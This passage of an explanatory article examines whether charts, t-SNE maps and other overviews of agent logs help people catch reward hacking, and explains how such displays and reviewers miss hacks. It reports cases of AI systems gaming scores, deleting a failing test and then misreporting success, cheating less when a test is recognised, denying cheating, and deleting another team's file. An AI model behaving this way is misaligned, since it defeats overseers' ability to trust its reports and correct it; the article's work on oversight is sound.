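# Can visual overviews of an AI system's behavior help people notice reward hacking?

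## Reward hacking and the displays used to look for it

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system gets a high score in training or on a test without doing what its designers intended. People who supervise training can look for it by reading records of what the system did, but a training run produces far more of these than anyone can read. Software can condense the records into an overview, which is a chart, map or summary that shows many attempts or single actions at once. It is still mostly unknown whether overviews help people catch reward hacking, because researchers have built many of these displays but have seldom compared people who use one with people who do not.

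### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, a simulated workbench or a computer with files and a command line. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number called the reward. It chooses actions using a policy, usually a neural network, and training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Engineers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training. Running an early checkpoint beside a late one shows how the behavior changed.

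A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task, written as a sequence $\tau = (o_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, o_T, a_T, r_T)$ of observations, actions and rewards. Training raises the average of the total reward $R(\tau) = \sum_t r_t$ over the trajectories the policy produces. For an agent built on a language model, the trajectory is a transcript of its instructions, its written reasoning, the commands it ran and their output.

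The reward is nearly always a proxy for something harder to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two examples. Designers who want working code check whether it passes a set of tests, and designers who want helpful conversation collect user ratings. Training responds only to the proxy, so where the proxy and the designers' aim differ, training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, even if it doesn't serve the aim.

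### What counts as a hack

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as behavior that appears successful under the evaluation signal but violates the intended objective. An agent that tries to repair a program and fails the tests is therefore not reward hacking. Neither is an agent that succeeds in a way nobody foresaw, if the success is the one its designers wanted. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators took for a mistake but that turned out to be good. A hack and a brilliant strategy can look much the same from outside, since both are unusual and both score well. Telling them apart requires knowing what the designers wanted, and designers rarely write all of that down.

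Failed attempts at cheating fall outside the definition because they violate the intent but don't earn a high score. Anyone supervising a model would still want to know about them. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organization METR, reports many such attempts in tests of OpenAI's model o3.

The best-known hack comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race as quickly as possible. DeepMind (2020) explained that the agent also got reward for hitting green blocks along the track, so the optimal policy was to go in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. A few seconds of video of the boat circling are enough to see that something is wrong.

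OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a case of reward hacking that misled the people whose judgments of video clips provided the reward. A simulated robot that was meant to grasp an object learned to exploit the single camera angle by placing its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers then added visual cues to the display so that people could judge depth.

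Coding agents can interfere with their own checks more directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to update a program's integration tests. When it could not get one test to pass, it deleted the test, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user that the tests had been converted. This happened in ordinary use, with no training reward at stake. Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Models do the same kind of thing in training. Rogero quotes the reasoning of an OpenAI model that planned to make a verification function always return true.

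### How common it is in late 2026

The newest models cheat at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates from the same test of 4.1% each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, between 16.6% and 44.1% for four models with downloadable weights, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small gaps between models mean little, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The test also counts behavior other than tampering with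 a scorer. For example, one agent, told to free up space in a shared store of build files, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The same models rank differently on other tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), reports cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5 on an unfinished benchmark, whereas the two are level in Gray Swan's results. In one environment built to tempt the model, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when a line in the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Peralice calls these results very tentative. If they hold, a low rate in a recognizable test may understate how often the model cheats elsewhere.

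A hack's base rate is the share of all trajectories or actions in which it occurs, and it determines how many transcripts a person would have to read to find one. At the rate Gray Swan measured for Gemini 3.8 Flash, someone reading transcripts at random would probably find a hack in the first or second. At the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, fifty transcripts would contain fewer than one on average. Asking the agent is no substitute for reading its transcripts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

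### Why the reward curve is not enough

The standard display in reinforcement learning is the reward curve, which plots average reward against training time. It rises when the agent learns to solve the task, and it rises in the same way when the agent learns to game it. For a task with a pass or fail score, the arithmetic is short. Let $s$ be the share of attempts that pass because the agent solved the task and $c$ the share that pass because it cheated. The curve plots

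$$p = s + c,$$

and any value of $p$ fits many combinations of $s$ and $c$. The curve can even climb while honest solving declines, provided that cheating grows faster.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports pass rates with and without cheating for 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but it fell to 26.1% when passes that involved cheating were excluded. Readers could not detect this 15.4-point difference from the overall pass rate alone. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold.

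Scores can sometimes reveal a hack. When cheating scores far higher than honest work, the cheating runs stand out at the top, and METR found some of o3's hacks by inspecting runs with abnormally high scores. That method didn't help with METR's other set of tasks, where many scores were pass or fail and none could exceed 1. Comparing two training curves can also help. Rogero reproduces a chart in which the developers of the Qwen models plotted a coding score over training, with and without software that blocked a hack. A gap between two such curves gives information that neither curve gives alone, but someone has to know about the hack before they can block it.

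### The main kinds of overview

Reading every trajectory becomes impractical as the number of trajectories grows. Roth and colleagues point out that automated judges, which are language models prompted to flag misbehavior in trajectories, can be unreliable and expensive. An overview leaves the judgment to a person but changes what that person looks at. The boat race is useful for comparing the main designs because the hack is simple and would look different in each.

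The simplest display plots how many times some event occurs in each trajectory over the course of training. For the boat, a curve of green blocks hit would rise while a curve of races finished stayed near zero. The display is easy to read, but somebody has to choose the events beforehand, and a person who thinks to count finished races must already partly suspect the problem.

A map of actions doesn't require such a guess. Software turns each action or situation into a long list of numbers, and a projection method such as t-SNE plots the lists as points in two dimensions, so that similar ones tend to land close together. The tool Hodoscope draws maps of this kind for language-model agents. The circling boat would appear as a dense clump, but so would any common, harmless maneuver, so a map usually needs a comparison group, a second set of trajectories from human players or an earlier checkpoint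 in which the clump is missing.

Other tools cut trajectories into short clips, group similar clips and show a few from each group. The viewer sees the behavior itself, and a large group of identical turns would be hard to overlook. But a rare hack may fall into a large group of similar-looking clips and never be shown.

Highlights go further and reduce the agent's behavior to a short video. An algorithm picks the moments, such as those where, by the agent's own estimates, the choice of action matters most. For the boat, these might be tight turns and near collisions. Because the algorithm can only pick moments that happened, a viewer could watch them all without realizing that the boat never finishes.

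A flowchart merges many trajectories into boxes for the steps and arrows for their order. The boat would appear as a loop with no arrow leading to the finish line. For a coding agent, the sign of reward hacking would be a box for editing the tests between a failed test run and a successful one. If the software labels the test edits as "edit code", the hack looks like ordinary work.

In 1996 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a rule that designers of information displays still repeat: overview first, zoom and filter, then details on demand. On a map of the boat's actions, a viewer would look at the whole map, zoom in on the clump, filter out the early checkpoints and then click on a point to play the clip behind it. That last step, from a point in the overview to the raw record, is called drill-down. It matters most for finding reward hacking because a clump shows only that the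 agent does something often. Shneiderman's rule comes from experience building such displays and does not establish that people who follow it detect more.

*A Comprehensive Workflow for Effective Imitation and Reinforcement Learning with Visual Analytics* (Metz, Schlegel and colleagues, 2022) describes an application for training agents that includes much of this sequence. It shows reward episode by episode, maps similar situations close together and opens checkpoints so that users can watch the policy act. The designers linked the reward figures to a step-by-step replay so that users could spot reward hacking. In the one case they report, a model of how fish move in schools, the views exposed faults such as episodes that ended too early. They did not measure whether users found more hacks with the tool than without it.

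### Four tasks for a reviewer

Saying that an overview "helps" doesn't specify which task it helps with. A reviewer (a person who inspects an agent's behavior and judges whether it is acceptable) has at least four tasks, and studies often don't distinguish between them.

One task is noticing that something is odd, and the case for overviews is clearest here. An outlying score, a clump on a map or a strange clip can each alert a viewer.

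Recognizing the oddity as a hack takes closer inspection. Both of METR's methods, picking out high scores and having another model report suspicious runs, produced many false positives. A reviewer can also miss a real hack. When a grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice skimmed them, found the model's explanations convincing and suspected bugs in the grader. A closer look at the record beneath the summary showed that the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed from those in its code.

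Estimating how common a hack is requires a fair sample or a full count. High scores had exposed hacking in three families of tasks. When METR examined every run in those families, it found far more, because the failed attempts had not scored well enough to attract attention. Estimates can be badly wrong. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes, while earlier audits of the same benchmark had found it in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The denominators differ, and the models may too, but a reader of the earlier audits would have thought the problem marginal.

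The last task is to conclude that no hack is present, and here a good display can do harm. Roth and colleagues planted several loopholes in a set of text games and recorded which ones each model used. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 never opened the hidden file that held the answer, but it exploited a planted bug in 28% of trajectories. A reviewer whose overview counted only openings of that file would have seen zero and could easily have cleared the model. False reassurance is a rise in confidence beyond what the inspection justifies, and its size can be calculated with probability theory. An experiment can detect it only if people review both clean agents and agents that hack, and if the experimenters record people's confidence as well as their answers.

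## What an overview can and cannot show in principle

A reviewer who relies on an overview notices a hack only if five conditions hold. The hack must leave a trace in the log. The software that condenses the log into a display must preserve that trace, and the trace must be visible on the screen. The reviewer must then look at that part of the screen and understand what the trace means.

The conditions form a chain, so their chances multiply. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the hack leaves a trace, $q_2$ the chance that an existing trace survives condensing, and $q_3$, $q_4$ and $q_5$ the chances for the remaining conditions in the same order. The reviewer notices the hack with probability

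$$d = q_1 q_2 q_3 q_4 q_5.$$

The product $d$ can be low even when all five values are fairly high. For example, the invented values 0.9, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give a $d of only about 0.41. Nobody seems to have measured the real values for reward hacking. Mathematicians and visualization researchers have worked out how the conditions can fail, but mostly with other kinds of data, and their results do not show how often reviewers of trained agents miss hacks for these reasons.

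*Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) describes a similar chain for charts in general: collecting the data, processing it, drawing it and reading the result. It points out that an early error may do no harm until a later choice hides it. For example, missing values can be obvious in a plot with one dot per value but invisible in a histogram.

### What never reaches the log

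An overview cannot show behavior that nobody recorded. For example, an overview built from the grasping robot's single-camera video would have misled people just as the video did. Similarly, if a coding agent runs a script that rewrites the tests, and the log records the command but not the changed files, the cheating looks like a routine command.

Crime maps show how missing data can affect an entire overview. McNutt and colleagues note that these maps usually draw on emergency calls and police reports, which leave out much financial crime. A map of white-collar crime highlights different parts of the same city.

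### Different records, same picture

An overview condenses a log, so many different logs produce the same display. The statistician Francis Anscombe gave the classic demonstration in 1973, when he published four sets of eleven points. In each set the mean of $x$ is 9, the mean of $y$ is 7.50, the correlation is about 0.816 and the best-fitting line is $y = 3 + 0.5x$. But the sets look very different when plotted. One is a loose upward trend, another is a smooth curve, the third is a straight line with one stray point, and the last is a vertical stack with one point far off to the side.

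Anscombe never explained how he found his examples, but such examples are easy to make. Matejka and Fitzmaurice (2017), in *Same Stats, Different Graphs*, wrote a program that nudges points at random toward a target shape and rejects any move that changes the means, spreads or correlation at two decimal places. Starting from the Datasaurus, Alberto Cairo's dinosaur-shaped scatterplot, the program produced a series of quite different pictures with the same statistics. Van Wageningen, Telea and Mchedlidze (2026), in *Same Stats, Different Graphs Made Simple and Fast by Linear Transformations*, shift, stretch and shear almost any shape to give it the required statistics without a search. This works because only five statistics have to match, whereas a plot of 182 points has 364 coordinates.

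Drawing the data, as people often recommend, can still hide differences between datasets. Matejka and Fitzmaurice constructed six differently shaped datasets that all give an identical boxplot.

Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*, call a change in the data that leaves the picture unchanged a confuser. If $r$ stands for storing the data in a computer and $v$ for drawing it, a change $\alpha$ is a confuser when

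$$v \circ r \circ \alpha = v \circ r,$$

which means that changing the data first and then storing and drawing it gives the same picture as leaving the data alone. The reward curve has an important one, the replacement of honest passes by cheating ones. A chart that counts file edits per trajectory has another, since it looks the same whether the agent edited the program or the tests.

Confusers, where different data produce the same chart, are common. Mehta, Kindlmann and Kale (2025), in *Designing for Disclosure in Data Visualizations*, examined 425 examples of visualization techniques from research papers and found confusers in 307 of them, most often because the designer had left out some of the variables. The collection covers distinct techniques, so the figure is not a rate for charts in everyday use. It also includes no interactive displays, where a viewer might recover some of what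 is missing. Mehta and colleagues conclude that a chart can show everything only if the dataset is small or simple, so they advise designers to decide which differences to lose. A display of coding agents could usually leave out the names of variables in the code without harm, but not the names of edited files. Choosing well requires some idea of what a hack might look like.

A confuser depends only on the display, while a visualization mirage also involves a reader who draws a conclusion. McNutt and colleagues use the term for a chart that seems on a quick reading to support a message that a closer look at the chart, the data or the analysis would undermine. In their main example, a chart of total world energy use shows a sharp fall in 2012 because many countries' figures for that year are missing. Plotting the average instead makes energy use appear to jump, because the remaining countries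 are rich and use a lot of energy. Neither line shows that figures are missing.

The boat-racing agent could produce a similar mirage. Suppose the software recorded lap times only for completed laps. The average lap time might then improve during training while the boat finished fewer and fewer laps. To a supervisor looking at the chart, the agent would appear to be learning to race.

### How t-SNE draws a map

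Maps of actions condense the log in a more complicated way, using a projection method to turn each action's list of numbers, $x_i$, into a position $y_i$ on a flat page. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) sets out the steps of the most popular method, t-SNE, and proves several limits on what its maps can show.

The program first converts distances into affinities, which express how strongly each point counts another as a neighbor. The affinity of point $i$ for point $j$ is

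$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

The affinity between two points falls quickly with distance, and each point's affinities add up to 1. The program adjusts the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point until every point has effectively the same number of neighbors. The user sets this number, called the perplexity. The program then averages each pair's affinities in the two directions and divides by the number of points, $n$, to get a single affinity, $P_{ij} = (P_{i|j} + P_{j|i})/2n$.

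Next the program places the points on the page and computes affinities there too, with a formula that falls off more slowly:

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}.$$

Finally, it moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch $\sum_{i \neq j} P_{ij} \log (P_{ij}/Q_{ij})$, and stops when small moves no longer reduce it. The finished map keeps strong neighbors together as far as possible, but its other features are much less reliable.

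### Reading size, distance and separation

The size of a clump is a poor guide to how varied its contents are. Suppose two groups contain the same number of actions and lie far apart, but one is ten times as spread out as the other. The program makes $\sigma_i$ ten times as wide for the spread-out group, so the factor of ten cancels in the formula and both groups have the same internal affinities. The map then tends to draw them at about the same size. A hundred different honest solutions could therefore take up as much space as a hundred copies of one trick.

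Distances between clumps are unreliable for a related reason. When two groups are far apart, the affinities between them are almost zero, and would still be almost zero if the groups were ten times farther apart. The mismatch weights each pair by $P_{ij}$, so these pairs have little influence on the layout. A reviewer who sees a suspicious clump beside a harmless one therefore cannot conclude that the two behaviors are similar.

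The white space around a clump can also mislead. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance in the data multiplies each exponential in the affinity formula by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$. This factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and the map does not change. For example, two groups might have squared distances of 1 within each group and 9 between them, so that points in different groups are three times as far apart as points in the same group. Adding 1,000 makes the squared distances 1,001 and 1,009, so the distances now differ by only 0.4%, but the dataset still has the same t-SNE maps, with the same clean gap.

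t-SNE ignores equal amounts added to a point's distances from all the others. Bergam and colleagues use this fact to prove that for any clustered dataset, there is another with clusters as weak as one likes and exactly the same possible maps. They built such a dataset from measurements of 2,638 cells, and its map is hard to tell apart from the original's. The same property also usefully filters out noise, because details peculiar to a single action add roughly equal amounts to its distance from every other action. A clump on the map may therefore reflect a real tendency, but its crisp edges don't show how strong that tendency is.

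Conversely, nearly identical data can produce completely different maps. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all equally far apart, changed the distances by no more than 1%, and got very different pictures. They chose the changes to produce this effect, so ordinary data may be more stable. Still, anyone who maps two checkpoints separately and compares the pictures risks mistaking a layout artifact for a change in behavior. Placing both checkpoints on one map removes that risk. Density-difference maps, which have exposed hacks in practice, require such a shared map.

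For reward hacking, the most worrying result is that t-SNE maps can hide outliers. Every point's affinities add up to 1 however isolated it is, so the program has to place it near something. Bergam and colleagues prove that on a large t-SNE map, the gap between one point and all the rest can never be much more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest. In practice, the gap seldom exceeded 0.2 times that width. When they mapped 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the ordinary records. Principal component analysis, an older method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, separated most of the frauds from the ordinary records.

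Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) are more favorable on this point in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*. From earlier benchmarks and user studies, they judge that t-SNE and UMAP, a newer and similar method, are suitable for finding neighbors, clusters and outliers, but not for judging distances, density or how well classes separate. Their outlier task includes deciding whether a point belongs to a cluster, which may be easier than showing how extreme it is. The fraud example is closer to a reviewer's problem, since a hack with a base rate of 1% is also a small minority among many ordinary cases. One dataset doesn't settle the dispute, but it is reason enough not to treat a map with no visible outliers as evidence that the log contains no odd behavior.

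Switching methods helps only partly. In preliminary tests by Bergam and colleagues, UMAP also produced similar plots for the cell data and its impostor. Principal component analysis handled the impostors better, but *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that it shows clusters less accurately. Quality scores for projections can also miss distortion. Van Wageningen and colleagues cite earlier work that reshaped a projection into an elephant with little change in its scores.

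A flat map cannot show every pattern of resemblance accurately. Suppose one action closely resembles six others that do not resemble one another. At most five points on a flat page can lie within a given distance of a central point and farther than that from each other, so the map must get some relationship wrong. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves that for the great majority of possible neighbor patterns, the number of dimensions needed to preserve them grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of points. The patterns in real logs are not random, so they may be easier to map. Even so, it is safer to use a map to choose which transcripts to read than to measure anything from it.

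### From the screen to the reviewer

A trace can survive condensing and still be impossible to see. On a map 1,000 pixels square, 100,000 dots five pixels wide would need almost twice the available area, so many dots must lie under others. If the software draws the hacks first, later dots may hide them. Making the dots transparent helps with crowding, but a lone dot can then fade into the background, as *Teru Teru Bōzu* (2023), an essay on combining simple charts, points out. Mehta and colleagues found 12 examples of meaningful differences that were displayed but were too small for people to perceive.

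According to *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (Reda, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), human vision also condenses an image into summary statistics, so two different images with the same statistics can look alike. Minor design choices affect what stands out. People find a Q among many Os quickly and an O among many Qs slowly, but thicker letters make the slow search much easier. Thicker outlines on a map's dots might similarly help a reviewer spot the unusual one sooner.

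Where reviewers look depends on what they are looking for. Reda and colleagues note that software that predicts people's gaze from an image does poorly once viewers have a task in mind. Someone checking a training run for crashes may never study the part of the overview where the hack appears. Experiments have measured how much people overlook flaws in charts.

A reviewer can look in the right place and still misunderstand what happened, as when peralice at first believed Fable 5.2's accounts of its cheating runs. Reviewers can also misread the display. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis and found that 44% gave no reason for their choice of projection method. Several of the researchers they interviewed regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism". *A Critical Analysis* found that analysts commonly read meaning into the distances between clusters, even though the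 projection does not preserve those distances.

### How much reading it takes

Reading transcripts at random avoids the distortions of a map, and its success rate is easy to calculate. If a hack has a base rate of $p$, one random draw misses it with probability $1 - p$, and $k$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of meeting at least one case is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

| Base rate of the hack | 50 transcripts | 300 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
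|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one hack, a reviewer needs to read about $3/p$ random transcripts, where $p$ is the share of transcripts that contain one. If 300 random transcripts contain no hack, a base rate above 1% is unlikely, but 50 clean transcripts are still consistent with a rate of almost 6%.

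These figures hold only if the reviewer recognizes every hack they read. If the reviewer recognizes only half, the chance of finding a hack in 300 transcripts at a 1% hack rate falls from 95% to 78%. The sampled transcripts must also be spread over the whole log. Suppose all the hacks occur in one of fifty equally common tasks. A reviewer who picks ten tasks at random and reads thirty transcripts from each has about a 20% chance of finding a hack, because that is the chance that the ten tasks include the one with the hacks.

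An overview can improve on random reading by changing which transcripts the reviewer opens. Suppose a hack appears in 1% of all transcripts but in 10% of those in one cluster on a map. Fifty transcripts chosen at random from the whole log have a 39% chance of including the hack, while fifty chosen at random from that cluster are almost certain to include it. An overview can also reduce the chance of finding the hack, possibly to well below 39%, if the reviewer instead reads fifty clips that the software chose as typical of their groups.

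### False reassurance

When a reviewer finds no sign of reward hacking in an overview, the model may still be hacking. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of hacking before inspection, and reviewers using a certain overview catch 40% of the models that hack and never raise a false alarm. Out of 100 such models, 30 hack. The reviewers catch 12 and miss 18, so 88 models look clean, and 18 of those hack. Finding nothing therefore lowers the chance that a model hacks from 30% to about 20%.

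Bayes' rule gives the general result. With a prior chance $\pi$ and a detection rate $d$,

$$P(\text{hack} \mid \text{nothing seen}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose the reviewer believes that the display catches 90% of hacks. Putting $d = 0.9$ into the formula gives a chance of about 4% that the model is not clean. The inspection justified raising the reviewer's confidence that the model is clean from 70% to 80%, but it has risen to 96%. The extra 16 percentage points are false reassurance. The reviewer's arithmetic is correct, but the estimate of $d$ is too high.

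Such an overestimate is easy to make because reviewers don't see the hacks that the log omitted or the software merged into a harmless category. In the invented example of the five conditions, the reviewer understands a visible hack 90% of the time but notices only 41% of hacks overall. Reading transcripts carries a similar risk. If a model hacks in 1% of trajectories, someone who reads fifty at random has at most a 39% chance of noticing any hack.

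False alarms further weaken the evidence from a clean result. If reviewers flag 40% of the models that hack and 20% of the honest ones, 56 of the 70 honest models look clean, and the chance that a clean-looking model hacks is 24%. If they flag 40% of both groups, a clean result provides no information and the chance stays at 30%.

A second inspection adds most when it can fail for different reasons than the first. Another reviewer with the same display may notice a dot that the first one missed, but neither can see what a confuser has removed. *Teru Teru Bōzu* recommends combining charts so that each covers the others' weaknesses, for example a smooth curve for the overall shape with a mark for every raw value. Random transcripts can complement an overview in the same way, because a transcript still shows a test edit even if the software labeled it "edit code". If the two methods fail independently,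 and a clean display leaves a 20% chance of a hack that occurs in 1% of transcripts, fifty clean transcripts would lower that chance to about 13%.

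## Experiments on what people notice in charts

Reviewers can miss evidence of a reward hack that is on the screen, either because they never look at it or because they don't see what it means. Psychologists and visualization researchers have measured both failures, but with scatterplots, arrays of letters and medical scans, so their error rates don't apply directly to reward hacking. The experiments still show what makes people miss things, because they changed one circumstance at a time.

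### Flaws in simple charts

In *Looks Good To Me*, Correll, Li and colleagues tested whether people can spot faulty data in the charts analysts use for quick checks. They recruited 32 people online and dropped two who got every training question wrong. On each trial, a participant saw twenty small charts and had to pick the flawed one. Nineteen charts each showed 50 random values from a bell curve, and the other showed 50 values with a flaw that involved 10, 15 or 20 points.

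The flaw could be a spike of identical values, a clump of outliers at one end, or a gap in the middle where values were missing. Training logs could contain all three. A chart of episode lengths would have a spike if an agent found a shortcut that always took the same number of steps. Scores too high to earn without cheating would form a clump of outliers. The scores might have a gap in the middle if the agent either cheated to get full marks or failed outright.

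The researchers drew the data as histograms, density plots and dot plots. A histogram uses bars to show how many values fall into each bin, a density plot replaces the bars with a smooth curve, and a dot plot draws one see-through dot per value. The amount of detail visible depends on the number of bins in a histogram, the amount of smoothing in a density plot and the opacity of the dots in a dot plot.

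Participants picked the right chart 48.6% of the time, while guessing would have given 5%. If they guessed whenever they saw nothing, they saw the flaw in about 46% of trials. Individual scores ranged from 11% to 85%. Spikes were the easiest flaw to find (58.8%) and gaps the hardest (38.6%), with outliers in between. People did best with density plots overall. Density plots were clearly best for outliers (64.3%) but no better than dot plots for gaps. Histograms, which many data tools show first, were worst for gaps (25.5%).

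The settings mattered as much as the type of chart. Sturges' rule, a common formula for choosing the number of bins, gives seven for data like these. People found gaps 7% of the time with seven bins, barely better than guessing, and 36% of the time with fourteen. In one example, the flaw was that a fifth of the values were identical. Only 35% of participants found it in heavily smoothed density plots, but 85% found it when the researchers drew the same data as faint dots.

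Correll and colleagues also wrote a program that searched ordinary-looking chart settings for the ones that best hid a flaw. It found settings that made a chart of 50 values look almost the same after they added ten identical values. A careless default can therefore hide a flaw in an otherwise good chart without any warning to the viewer. Showing more detail doesn't always help. Light smoothing made spikes stand out, but heavy smoothing made outliers easier to find, because it widened the clump of outliers and blended other stray values into the main curve. A reviewer who doesn't know what kind of hack to expect should look at more than one setting.

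The task was easier than real inspection. Participants knew that one chart was flawed and which kind of flaw to look for, and the flaws involved at least ten of a chart's 50 points, whereas a hack might affect only 1% of points. But the participants were not experts, took about eleven seconds per answer and could not adjust the charts. An experienced engineer who could adjust them with a slider might do much better.

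Every set contained a flaw and participants had to choose a chart, so the experiment could not measure how often people wrongly pass a flawed chart as clean. Sultanum, Bromley and Correll (2024) provide some evidence on this in *Data Guards*, for which they interviewed eight people who build dashboards and ten who rely on them. The users tended to notice a problem only when a number differed from what they expected. One said, "I do trust the data because I don't have a choice." Sultanum and colleagues conclude that when people cannot see discrepancies, they can come to trust the data by default. That resembles false reassurance, but we cannot tell from interviews how common or how large the effect is.

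### Gorillas in the data

What people notice also depends on what they are trying to do. In a 1999 experiment, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count the passes in a video of a basketball game. About half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit who walked into the scene and pounded their chest. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness.

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, adapted the experiment to data analysis. They invented a dataset with the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took on one day. A plot of one against the other showed a gorilla waving. They asked one group of students to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in their average steps, and then to report anything else they could conclude. They asked the other group only what they concluded from the data.

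Of the 19 students with hypotheses, 14 missed the gorilla, compared with 5 of the 14 without. Yanai and Lercher reported that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to find it, but that figure is an odds ratio. Those students found it at about 2.4 times the rate of the others (64% against 26%). Many students in the hypothesis group missed it because they never plotted the data; they could answer the set questions by calculation alone.

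The experiment had 33 students, so its result is far from certain. In *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau reanalyzed the counts. They found the data about six times as likely if hypotheses make people miss the gorilla as if hypotheses have no effect. Someone who started with even odds between these two possibilities should end up about 86% sure that hypotheses make people miss it. If the analysis also allows that hypotheses might help people notice the gorilla, the factor falls to about three. They consider the effect plausible but the evidence modest.

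Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, object to the conclusion on other grounds. They argue that nobody explores data without expectations, because even a vague hunch determines what counts as interesting. They compare the gorilla to a gorilla-shaped cloud, which a meteorologist would be right to ignore. They say the experimenters misdirected the students as a magician would, and that people who knew to look for something unusual would presumably have found it.

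In their reply, *The data-hypothesis conversation* (2021), Yanai and Lercher say that the experiment was meant to test whether a hypothesis distracts. They used the gorilla only to tell whether a student had plotted the data. They add that the critics used "hypothesis" to mean almost any thought, whereas scientists use it to mean an idea they set out to test.

Reviewers of trained agents have to look at the right chart and then recognize the hack in it. Yanai and Lercher are right about the first step. A reviewer who finds the crash rate and the average score in order may never open the map that would show the hack. An open invitation to look further may not prevent this, because the students with hypotheses also received one. Felin and colleagues are right about the second step, that recognizing a discovery takes knowledge. Unlike a gorilla, which anyone would recognize, a cluster of edits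 to test files looks suspicious only to someone who knows that the agent was supposed to leave the tests alone.

People can also miss a large shape in a chart they are looking at. In *Jurassic Mark*, Boger, Most and Franconeri showed people a scatterplot in two colors. Of the viewers who were looking for patterns in the blue points, 93% failed to notice that the green points formed a dinosaur. Overviews of agents often use color to separate groups too, such as two checkpoints. A reviewer who concentrates on the new checkpoint's points could miss a strange pattern in the old one's.

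### Radiologists and the unexpected

Even experts can miss a conspicuous anomaly when they are looking for something else. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules in five CT scans. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and, on average, about ten nodules. In the last scan, a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it. Those 20 spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

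The radiologists were looking for small, bright nodules, which looked quite different from the large, dark gorilla. Training may have helped a little, since *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that four of the 24 radiologists saw the gorilla and none of the novices did. However, the difference was small, and so were both groups.

People can therefore look at something without noticing it. If a tool records which transcripts a reviewer has opened, that record shows the reviewer had the chance to see a hack, but not that they would have recognized one while checking for something else.

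Some people may take in more than they report. In other experiments, people who said they had noticed nothing unusual still beat chance when asked to guess the unexpected object's color or position. A direct question, such as whether the agent touched the tests, might therefore bring out an observation that "Did you see anything odd?" would not, although a supervisor can only ask direct questions about hacks they have thought of.

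The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* notes that radiologists who find one abnormality in an image are less likely to notice others. Someone reviewing an AI system's behavior might likewise stop searching too soon after finding one hack. Roth and colleagues' text games would be a good place to test this because they contain several planted loopholes.

### Rare targets

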